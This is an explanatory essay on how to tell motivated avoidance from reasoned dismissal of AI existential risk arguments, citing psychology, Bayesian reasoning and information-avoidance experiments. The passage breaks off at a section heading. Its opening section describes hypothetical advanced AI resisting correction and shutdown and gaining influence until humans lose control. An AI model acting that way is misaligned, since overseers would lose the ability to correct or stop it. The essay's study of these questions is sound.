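# Telling motivated avoidance from reasoned dismissal of AI risk arguments

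## What is the difference between avoiding an argument and rejecting it?

AI risk arguments claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Some well-informed people find these arguments convincing and others dismiss them. Those who are convinced often say that the doubters push the arguments away because the conclusion is frightening, bad for business, or embarrassing to admit to. That is surely true sometimes, but at other times a person has read the argument and found a flaw in it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and psychologists have struggled for decades with the same difficulty on subjects as different as the death penalty and the health effects of coffee.

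People are usually called "concerned" if they assign a substantial probability to an AI catastrophe and "skeptics" if they assign a very low one. These labels don't indicate motive, since people in either camp may have reached their view through good or bad reasoning.

### What the arguments claim

The best-known version of the argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out step by step, starts from systems that match or surpass people at nearly every mental task. Whatever final goal such a system has, the intermediate goals of staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to the final goal help it succeed. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. The system's abilities might also grow very fast if each version can help to design a better one. A system whose goals conflicted with human interests would then have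 both a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so. The end state is "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists slower and less dramatic routes to loss of control, including a gradual build-up of economic, cultural and governmental influence in AI systems and a deliberate human decision to release highly autonomous ones.

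Informed estimates of the danger vary, but they are not negligible. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is a lower bar than extinction. For the period to 2100, the median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Some forecasters doubted that any disaster would reach that size because they expected smaller accidents to push governments into adopting protective rules first. Other people can dispute that reason, and it can lead someone to a low estimate without wishful thinking.

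### How a wish bends a judgment

The standard account of motivated reasoning is psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguished two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Both goals change how people think. For example, subjects who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, though in Philip Tetlock's experiments this happened only if they knew they would have to justify themselves before they saw the information.

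A directional goal acts earlier in reasoning, by influencing what a person remembers and which rules of inference come to mind. Someone who wants to believe she will do well academically recalls more of her past successes than her failures. She may also form a theory about why people with her personality do well in exams. Her search feels thorough to her, and she does not notice that her memory also contains support for the opposite conclusion, or that she would have found it if she had wanted to reach that conclusion.

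Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion and not only by the wish to be right. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, that both wishes can be strong in the same person at the same time.

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". People who accuse their opponents of motivated reasoning tend to leave out this limit. In one set of experiments, researchers led some subjects to think that extraversion helps people succeed and others to think that introversion does. Extraverts and introverts both shifted their self-ratings towards the trait they had been led to think was useful, but in both conditions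 the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. In another experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a comparison group, but still opposed it. When people already hold firm views, a motive typically changes those views only to a limited degree.

A motivated skeptic of AI risk will nearly always have reasons and sincerely believe them, so neither the reasons nor the sincerity shows whether the skeptic has rejected an argument or avoided it. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems to be most common where information is ambiguous and easy to bend, and predictions about machines that nobody has built yet are very ambiguous. Their review also describes research on a tipping point, after which people confronted with overwhelming contrary evidence feel they have to change their minds,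 but neither side has evidence that strong about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### The same argument with a welcome conclusion

Motivated avoidance is keeping away from an argument, or rejecting it, because accepting it would be unpleasant or disadvantageous. Reasoned dismissal is rejecting an argument, or declining to spend time on it, for reasons the person would find equally convincing, on the same evidence, if the conclusion were welcome.

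Nearly everyone dislikes the prospect of human extinction, including people with excellent reasons for thinking it unlikely, so disliking the conclusion doesn't show that someone's rejection of the argument is motivated. The rejection counts as motivated only if the dislike affected it.

Three invented people, all of whom call the AI risk argument nonsense, show how this works out.

Piet sells AI tutoring software to schools. A friend sends him an essay about losing control of AI. He reads two paragraphs, decides that the writer got the idea from films, and closes it. A month earlier he read an essay that was no better argued but predicted that AI tutors would replace half of all textbooks, and he forwarded it to his investors, so his dismissal of his friend's essay is motivated.

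Ruth spent thirty years designing control systems for chemical plants. She reads the essay twice and objects to one step, from "staying switched on would be useful to the system" to "the system will resist being switched off". She thinks a system won't do something just because it would be useful, unless training has produced that behaviour. She once read an optimistic essay arguing that advanced AI would protect human institutions because stable institutions would be useful to it, and she rejected it at the same step. Her dismissal is reasoned, though it might still be mistaken.

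Samir, an economist, thinks that self-improving AI would have to wait for slow physical experiments, and he would think so regardless of what was at stake. That objection is his reason for lowering his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%. He also has a three-month-old daughter, and he finds that he can't keep the remaining 4% in mind, so he tells people the risk is zero and changes the subject, though he has no argument for lowering his estimate any further.

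Most real skeptics who have any motive at all probably resemble Samir. Hutmacher and colleagues think it plausible that bias in general comes from a mixture of what people want and what they already believed, which makes "motivated or reasoned?" a question of how much and seldom one of which. Piet, meanwhile, may be right. If the argument does fail at the step where Ruth stopped, then it fails, and Piet holds a true opinion that he did nothing to earn. (Whether the discovery of a motive should lower anyone's confidence in the belief is a separate question.)

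The definition also has to distinguish wishes from prior beliefs, which are the probabilities a person gives to claims before seeing new evidence. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people handle evidence on contested political questions, separates confirmation bias, in which existing beliefs determine how much weight a person gives to new evidence, from motivated reasoning, in which some goal other than accuracy does. Suppose Ruth marks the essay down because it clashes with everything she knows about control systems. She may be too rigid, but she isn't avoiding the argument, because she would also mark down an essay whose conclusion she liked if it clashed with the same knowledge.

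Researchers disagree about whether she is at fault. Some think an argument against a well-founded belief is more likely to contain a flaw, so it is rational to look harder for one. Others think evidence should be treated the same way whether or not it fits what a person already believes. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, whom Hutmacher and colleagues quote, thought that where to draw the line between rational skepticism and irrational bias was a question about norms that experiments may be unable to answer.

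The counterfactual test avoids part of this dispute, because Ruth can be as harsh as she likes and still pass if she is equally harsh with welcome conclusions. But the test takes her prior as given, and a prior can itself come from wishful thinking. If Ruth settled on her view of machines twenty years ago because the alternative would have spoiled her career, she passes the test today even though that motive still influences her judgment. Detecting it would require examining her intellectual history.

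### Why observers fall back on signs

We can't observe how Ruth would have responded to the same argument if human extinction were good news. The closest substitute is to give her a different argument with a happier conclusion and compare her responses, but this changes too much. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes this criticism of two standard experimental designs. In one of them, researchers describe identical study methods to everyone but vary the result, so that some people read a politically congenial conclusion and others an uncongenial one. This changes both how welcome the conclusion is and how well it fits what the reader already believed, and even a reader with no wishes about the answer would respond to the fit. Hutmacher and colleagues use the field's term for this, the observational equivalence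 problem. What people want to be true is mostly what they already believe, so explanations based on wishes and on prior beliefs predict the same behaviour.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use a design that avoids this problem for groups of people. A rational learner should reach the same conclusion whatever order she receives information in, so if learning one fact first changes how people take in the rest, something besides the evidence is probably influencing them. In the first experiment, that fact was which party's politicians endorsed a ballot proposition, and the order made no detectable difference. In the second, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they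 would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%.

This is a useful warning for disputes about AI. Endorsements from a participant's own party swayed voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did, but a rational voter who trusts her party would respond to them too. The experiment showed no sign that endorsements changed how people took in the other information. Having to argue a case apparently did, and most of what the public sees of the AI risk debate comes from people arguing a case. Still, the comparison is between groups, so it cannot show which participants read unfairly, and it is even weaker evidence about a particular skeptic who took part in no experiment. Little and Nunnari also observe that both sides of a political quarrel often end up equally sure that they read the evidence rationally and that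 bias drives the other side.

So observers rely on signs, which are behaviours they cite as evidence of motivated avoidance. The usual signs are refusing to engage, scrutinising unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones (which researchers have studied experimentally), shifting from one objection to another, reacting with anger, scorn or fear, and failing to update one's beliefs.

### What a sign is worth

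A sign can be very common among avoiders and still be no evidence of avoidance. If 90% of avoiders say that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction, and 90% of reasoned dismissers say so too, then hearing someone say it doesn't help an observer tell which group that person belongs to. The sign's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears among avoiders divided by how often it appears among reasoned dismissers. Kahan equates this ratio with what people ordinarily mean by the weight of the evidence.

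The numbers from here on are invented to show the arithmetic. Imagine 200 people who dismiss AI risk arguments, 100 of them avoiders and 100 reasoned dismissers. Suppose 60 of the avoiders and 40 of the reasoned dismissers refuse to read a recommended essay. The likelihood ratio for refusal is 60/40, or 1.5. Of the 100 people who refuse, 60 are avoiders, so an observer who initially put the chance that someone was an avoider at 50% should raise it to 60% after seeing them refuse. That is only slightly better than chance and far from enough to conclude that the person is avoiding the argument.

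The general rule is easiest in odds, where 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Several signs together can provide stronger evidence than one. If three signs each have a ratio of 1.5 and are independent, their combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, which raises even odds to a probability of about 77%. Independence here means that, among avoiders, knowing that someone shows one sign gives no hint about whether they show the others, and that the same is true among reasoned dismissers. If the three signs instead always occur together, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 60%.

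| What the observer sees (invented figures) | Combined ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks for one sign and it is absent | 0.67 | 40% | 14% |
| One sign | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Three signs that always occur together | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Three independent signs | 3.4 | 77% | 46% |
| Six independent signs | 11.4 | 92% | 74% |

The last column matters as much as the one beside it, because if only one dismisser in five is an avoider, three independent signs still leave the odds slightly against avoidance. Two observers can agree about everything a skeptic did and still disagree about whether the skeptic was avoiding the argument, because one of them assumed from the start that more skeptics are avoiders.

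Real signs of avoidance are unlikely to be independent. A reasoned dismisser who has had this conversation forty times might decline to have it again, be short with the person who asks, and not change her mind. An observer with a checklist would count three signs, all caused by boredom. Partial overlap like this removes most of the gain from additional signs. If, among people who show the first sign, 90% of avoiders and 80% of reasoned dismissers also show the second, the second sign has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. It raises the observer's confidence that the person is avoiding the argument from 60% to 63%.

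A worse problem with the 60 and the 40 is that such figures are hard to obtain. To count how often a sign appears in each group, a researcher needs people already sorted into avoiders and reasoned dismissers, but the sign was meant to be the way to sort them. Experiments that create a motive at random, like Little and Nunnari's, offer indirect evidence, but an observer who quotes a precise ratio for a real skeptic has made it up.

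### When every answer counts as proof

Even made-up ratios have to obey one rule. If a sign counts in favour of avoidance, its absence has to count against it. The invented figures do this. Half of the 200 people show the sign, so an observer who starts at 50% has an even chance of ending at 60% and an even chance of ending at 40%, and the average of those is the 50% she started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of AI risk arguments, states the general law in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*:

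P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the hypothesis that the person is an avoider, E is the sign, and P(H|E) is the probability of avoidance once the observer has seen the sign. The prior on the left must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after checking for the sign, each weighted by how likely she is to end up holding it.

Suppose she breaks the rule by deciding that a skeptic who ignores the essay is in denial and that one who answers it in five thousand words is rattled. If she would finish at 60% in both cases, the average is also 60%, so she should have been at 60% before the skeptic did anything. She has learned nothing from his behaviour, although it feels to her like confirmation.

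*Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the historical case of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote down how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but they treated calm as proof too, since they said witches were known for putting on a bold front. Onlookers at any one trial heard only one of these arguments, and each sounds passable by itself.

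In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) described the same pattern among friends in Vienna in 1919 who admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. They said that anyone who disagreed was refusing to see the truth, either because it went against their class interest or because of repressions that no analyst had yet treated. Popper once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He came to think that a theory which no conceivable event could refute has a serious defect, however many confirmations its admirers find. The claim that skeptics reject AI risk because they cannot face it can easily become a theory of this kind.

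The observer has a defence, because there may be more than one type of avoider. People on average prefer information that suits them, but some seek out unwelcome information to find fault with it. Strongly prejudiced people, for example, pay close attention to facts that contradict their stereotypes so they can explain them away. Hutmacher and colleagues accept that turning towards unwelcome information and turning away from it can both indicate motivated reasoning, and they give this as one reason findings about either are hard to interpret.

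An observer can treat both silence and fury as signs of avoidance, but only if she counts an ordinary reply in the skeptic's favour. For example, 40% of avoiders might stay silent, 40% might reply furiously and at length, and 20% might do something ordinary, such as naming the step they reject and leaving it there. Among reasoned dismissers, the figures might be 25%, 25% and 50% (all of these are invented too). Silence and fury would then each be 1.6 times as likely from an avoider as from a reasoned dismisser, and either one would raise an even-handed observer's estimate that the skeptic is avoiding the argument from 50% to 62%. An ordinary reply would be only 0.4 times as likely and would lower her estimate to 29%, a larger shift than either extreme produces. She also has to decide what would count as an ordinary reply before she reads the skeptic's.

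## Does refusing to engage with the arguments show avoidance?

Refusal is the easiest sign to observe, because one can tell that someone has not read a book without judging tone or fairness. Economists and psychologists have also studied refusal closely in other settings, such as medical tests and games played for small sums.

In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) set two conditions for counting a failure to get information as "active" avoidance. The person must know that the information exists, and she must either have free access to it or be someone who would turn it down even if it were free. Most failures to find things out don't meet both conditions. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may dislike the expense, dread the result or both, and she may use the expense as an excuse, even to herself. Getting information also takes time, so Golman and colleagues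 exclude people who ignore something to save their attention for other things.

A book on AI risk takes perhaps ten hours to read, so declining it doesn't by itself meet the second condition. Researchers get around this problem by making the information free or by charging people to avoid it. In one experiment that Golman and colleagues review, Ganguly and Tasoff offered people test results for two incurable herpes viruses. 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. People wouldn't pay $10 just to save the time it takes to hear a test result, so these participants were avoiding the result itself.

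Motives are harder to identify outside the laboratory. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, and 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Only 23% of those who stayed away said fear was the reason. Some of the others may have been afraid without admitting it, but an observer who assumed they were all afraid would probably have been wrong about many of them.

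### People who could know and don't ask

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that causes involuntary movements and mental decline, usually from early middle age, and kills about twenty years after it begins. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show whether they did. There is no cure, but the result matters for decisions about children, savings and retirement.

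Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk and had not taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7% took it, including about 5% who had not yet shown any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and the full cost was perhaps twice that.

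Low uptake of testing is weak evidence of avoidance by itself, since people also neglect their retirement savings. The untested people's beliefs are stronger evidence. At each visit, an investigator examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the conclusion, and they estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. As the real probability rose from 50% towards 100%, their average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among those the investigator was at least 99% confident had the disease, 11% said there was no chance they carried the gene. Untested people also mostly behaved like people who knew they were healthy, for instance in how often they retired.

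Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people enjoy hopeful expectations for their own sake. For someone who would otherwise carry on as if she were healthy, the test is worth

value of the test = p × (Ω − δ) − C

Here p is the probability that she carries the gene, Ω is what she loses by planning for the wrong future if she carries it, δ is the pleasure of looking forward to a healthy life, and C is the cost of the test. If δ is larger than Ω, the value of testing is negative at every level of risk, and she will refuse the test even when it is free. If Ω is larger, the value grows with p. This fits another finding, that people whose symptoms had worsened were more likely to get tested.

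If the model is right, people with no influence over AI have the most reason to avoid information about its risks. An office worker who became convinced that a catastrophe was likely could do little to prevent it and might change few of her plans, so her Ω is small, but she has as much peace of mind to lose as anybody else. The severity of the threat may also matter. The University of Zurich describes an experiment on air pollution and life expectancy in which 2,031 people across India were more likely to avoid information when the potential consequences were more serious.

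The untested people in the Huntington's study hardly changed their beliefs in response to symptoms in their own bodies, and the cost of a test can't explain that. A skeptic who declines to read an essay has done only the equivalent of not taking the test, and that refusal alone doesn't show motivated avoidance.

### When knowing would be inconvenient

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) examines a different motive, the wish to be selfish without feeling selfish. A participant chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. Another participant receives $1 or $5 depending on her choice, but she doesn't know which option is better for him. She can find out for free by clicking a button. If she learns that A leaves him with $1, she has to give up a dollar or knowingly take it at his expense.

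In the original experiment, 44% chose without clicking. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, with rates in single studies ranging from 16% to 73%. Some of that spread is due to the layout of the screen. In one of Grossman's experiments, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose it actively, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Never getting round to opening a link is therefore weaker evidence of avoidance than opening it and closing the page.

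Many researchers took the refusals as a sign of self-deception, since more people declined the information than behaved selfishly when they had it. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with a control group. The only difference was that a third person received the $6 or $5, so the person choosing had nothing to gain and no selfishness to hide from herself. Many people still didn't click. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, concern for self-image accounted for at most 19% to 34% of the refusals. Exley and Kessler suggest laziness, inattention and confusion as possible reasons for the rest, along with reluctance to trade one person's interests against another's and dislike of bad news, which are both closer to avoidance.

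These percentages imply that people with their own money at stake declined the information at most about 1.2 to 1.5 times as often as people without. This low ratio is a rough empirical counterpart to a likelihood ratio. It compares people who had a selfish reason to avoid the information with people who had none, which is a cruder division than the one between avoiders and reasoned dismissers.

Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) tested whether people avoid information about AI, though only about AI that assesses loans. Participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI system as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the system's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of how it had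 reached them. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were especially likely to choose the predictions and skip the explanations, which might reveal that the system penalised borrowers for race or gender. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on the outcome. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

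The bonus thus explains a modest part of the refusals. A second experiment by Chan suggests that people can also turn down useful information because they haven't worked out that it would be useful. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of why the system had labelled a borrower high risk. They then received free private information that made the explanation more useful, and their offers fell by 25.6%. When Chan guided them through the reasoning, the offers rose by 23.7%.

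These participants all turned down facts, whereas an AI risk argument is a case for a conclusion. *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* reports the nearest experiment on arguments, in which most people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money to avoid hearing from the other side. Since they gave up that chance, saving time isn't an obvious explanation. But many of them had probably already heard the other side's case dozens of times, and a person can make that choice to avoid irritation without fearing that she will be persuaded. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with skeptics and arguments about AI catastrophe.

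### Reasons to leave an argument alone

Refusing to consider an argument is easier to defend than refusing to learn the result of a Huntington's test. The test is reliable no matter who takes it, but a reader who can't spot a clever mistake in an argument may end up further from the truth than if she had never read it.

The simplest defence of not engaging is lack of time. A physicist who is sent designs for perpetual motion machines doesn't study each one, and nobody thinks she is afraid of them. Someone can also take the word of colleagues whose judgment she respects, if they have read the AI risk literature and found it weak, as everyone does on most subjects. Those colleagues may be avoiding the issue, but that would be their motive, not hers.

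The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, describes a more general policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that his finding an argument in this field persuasive was almost no evidence that it was true, and he went back to believing the professional archaeologists. He thinks most people are right to treat clever arguments in unfamiliar fields this way, because someone who acted on every argument he couldn't refute would be easily taken in by cults and quacks.

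Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a layman finds 80% of clever arguments for true conclusions convincing, and 70% of clever arguments for false ones. For him, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 80/70, or about 1.14. If he gave the conclusion a 5% chance before reading, being convinced should raise that to just under 6%. A specialist who is convinced by 80% of the arguments for true conclusions but only 20% of those for false ones has a ratio of 4, so being convinced should raise her estimate from 5% to about 17%. The layman can reasonably decide that such a small change doesn't justify spending ten hours on the book, but the specialist has much less excuse for skipping it.

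A layman who won't evaluate the arguments has to rely on what experts think, which gives skeptics less support than they might hope. Unlike archaeologists, AI experts don't largely agree with one another, and the median estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were low but not negligible. Someone who defers to them should therefore hold a modest probability with a lot of uncertainty around it. If he says instead that the whole idea is nonsense, his view must come from something other than deference to experts.

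### Knowing that a conclusion is false without finding the flaw

Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because each time he reaches where the tortoise was, it has moved on. Most people can't say which step is wrong, but they still know that fast runners overtake slow ones.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl uses cases of this kind to defend closed-mindedness. Fantl calls a person open-minded towards an argument if she is willing to become less confident in her own view after studying the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Fantl argues that she often has no duty to be open-minded in this sense. Finding the bad step can take much more expertise than knowing that the conclusion is false, so her failure to find it may be weak evidence that the argument is sound. Fantl also argues that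 she often shouldn't engage with such an argument at all. If she engages with an open mind, she risks giving up something she knows, and if she engages with a closed one, she will often have to pretend to be open-minded, which is unfair to the person arguing with her.

On Fantl's view, a skeptic does nothing wrong by declining to engage with AI risk arguments, provided he knows their conclusion is false. This condition is hard to meet because we have no experience of machines more capable than people turning out to be harmless, whereas we can reject Zeno's argument that a fast runner never overtakes a slow one because we have all seen it happen. Knowing something also feels the same as being sure of it, so a skeptic who has merely talked himself into certainty will think Fantl's defence applies to him too.

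The dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke presented in a 1972 lecture later published as *On Two Paradoxes of Knowledge* (2011), shows how far this line of thought can go. Suppose a skeptic knows that AI will never cause a catastrophe. Any evidence that it will must then be misleading, because it supports something false. He can work this out before he sees any of the evidence. Since it is sensible to ignore evidence one knows to be misleading, he may ignore everything that anyone ever brings against his view. Each step looks harmless, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all future evidence against it.

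The main reply comes from Gilbert Harman, who discussed the paradox in *Thought* (1973) and pointed out that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A traveller who has read the timetable knows that her train leaves at nine. She can infer that if the station board shows twenty past nine, the board is wrong. But once she sees that time on the board, she no longer knows that the train leaves at nine, so she can't use that premise to dismiss the board. Roy Sorensen later added that her conditional belief, "if the board disagrees, it is misleading", is a peculiar kind of knowledge because she loses it just when she could use it.

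Harman's reply works against someone who has seen the evidence and dismisses it. It works less well against someone who resolves never to look at the board, since she keeps her knowledge by staying out of the station, and Kripke's puzzle also covers such resolutions. However, the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that a reasoner who updates correctly on free evidence can never expect to make worse decisions by looking at it first. An argument that takes ten hours to read isn't free, and a reader in Alexander's position with Velikovsky can't count on updating correctly. Neither reason excuses a skeptic who has the time and training to evaluate the argument.

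### People who have never met the argument

Someone who doesn't know an argument exists can't be avoiding it, and this matters even among professionals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew several technical ideas, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

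| Idea from AI safety research | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: getting AI systems to pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: very different goals lead to common sub-goals such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: building AI to do what a wiser humanity would want | 77% | 8% |

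Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who claimed to know it well or fairly well. Others had heard the term or knew a little about it. Still, most of the sample was unfamiliar with the concept, which is a central step in the best-known AI risk argument.

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The first group knew less about safety research. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn our AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field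 concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A person can also know an idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Worried people may also seek out the literature, rather than becoming worried by reading it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard, and their average estimate of the risk was already 50.5% before the event began.

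If unfamiliarity were the main cause, supplying the missing argument should change minds. On the related subject of automation, Lergetporer and colleagues found that workers underestimated how easily machines could take over their occupation, and that those randomly chosen to receive information about this became more concerned about their professional future. Field's passages had no clear effect, but each took less than five minutes to read, and one of the four deliberately avoided existential risk.

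The sample has weaknesses too. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 continued past the reading passage. At most about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. They knew the terms and worried about the risk, so these few could account for much of the correlation. The survey still gives an observer a strong reason to ask what a skeptic has come across before asking whether fear explains his skepticism.

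### When refusal is better evidence

Refusing to engage is stronger evidence of avoidance when innocent explanations become less plausible. A skeptic who turns down a public debate, as the psychologist Steven Pinker did in 2026, may simply think that debates reward showmanship. One who won't read a book may be short of time. But if he also turns down a two-page summary, an account from a colleague he trusts and a critical review by a fellow skeptic, lack of time and distrust of the source no longer explain much. Someone who read the main arguments five years ago and found them poor might refuse all these offers out of boredom, although we might expect him to want to know if anything has changed.

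It also helps to know which other arguments he refuses to engage with. In an experiment by Brock and Balloun that Golman and colleagues describe, people listened to speeches through static, which they could remove by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one asserting it, and non-smokers did the reverse. Clearing either speech took the same effort, so laziness can't explain the difference, but the listeners' existing beliefs might. Chan's loan officers likewise looked at the predictions and skipped the explanations. Piet, who sells tutoring software, reads essays about AI when they predict good sales. Someone who really follows Alexander's policy should also be unmoved by a clever argument that AI will cure all disease, if he can't check that one either.

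Making confident claims about arguments one hasn't read is harder to excuse than not reading them. People who decline to read them because of time pressure, deference or learned helplessness would naturally say "I don't know what they argue" or "I can't judge it". Even Fantl's closed-minded reader claims only that there is a flaw somewhere. A man who declines to read anything on the subject but says it all depends on machines learning to hate people is claiming to know the arguments, and anyone can test that by asking him to restate one. He may have picked up the idea second-hand, since, as Field notes, public discussion often presents cartoonish versions of the concern. But if someone shows him a paragraph in which a leading advocate rejects that idea, and he won't spend a minute reading it and keeps repeating the claim, lack of time is no longer a plausible reason.

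## Does harsher scrutiny of unwelcome arguments show bias?

Many skeptics do read AI risk arguments, but some look much harder for mistakes in them than in good news about AI. Psychologists have found the same unevenness on many other subjects. They mostly agree that it is common but disagree about whether it is a fault.

### Two invented studies of the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty.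 The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method couldn't explain a preference for one result.

For each study, the students saw a card with the result and then a description of the method, with criticisms. They rated the studies on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
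| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups preferred the study they agreed with. They also said reading the two studies had strengthened their views, a result known as attitude polarization. But after seeing only a study's results, both groups reported moving in the same direction, towards the death penalty after one study and away from it after the other. They moved apart only after reading about the methods and criticisms, which gave each side something to object to.

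Later studies have also found uneven ratings. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study finding deterrence 3.2 points higher than that of the opposing study, and opponents rated it 2.8 points lower. The gaps in the original experiment were 3.1 and 1.8 points. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found substantial unevenness when people judged essays on two controversial subjects.

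The polarization finding has not held up nearly as well. Lord and colleagues asked students how much they thought their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead measured views before and after the reading found that the two sides had moved apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people only occasionally move from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They distinguished this from forming an opinion for the first time.

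The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock varied how many studies on each side people read, and found that people moved towards the evidence whatever their initial views. Even among those with the most extreme views, each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. People can evidently call a study poor and still learn something from it. So when a skeptic criticizes an AI risk argument, an observer can't assume that the argument had no effect on him.

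### A medical test and a set of political arguments

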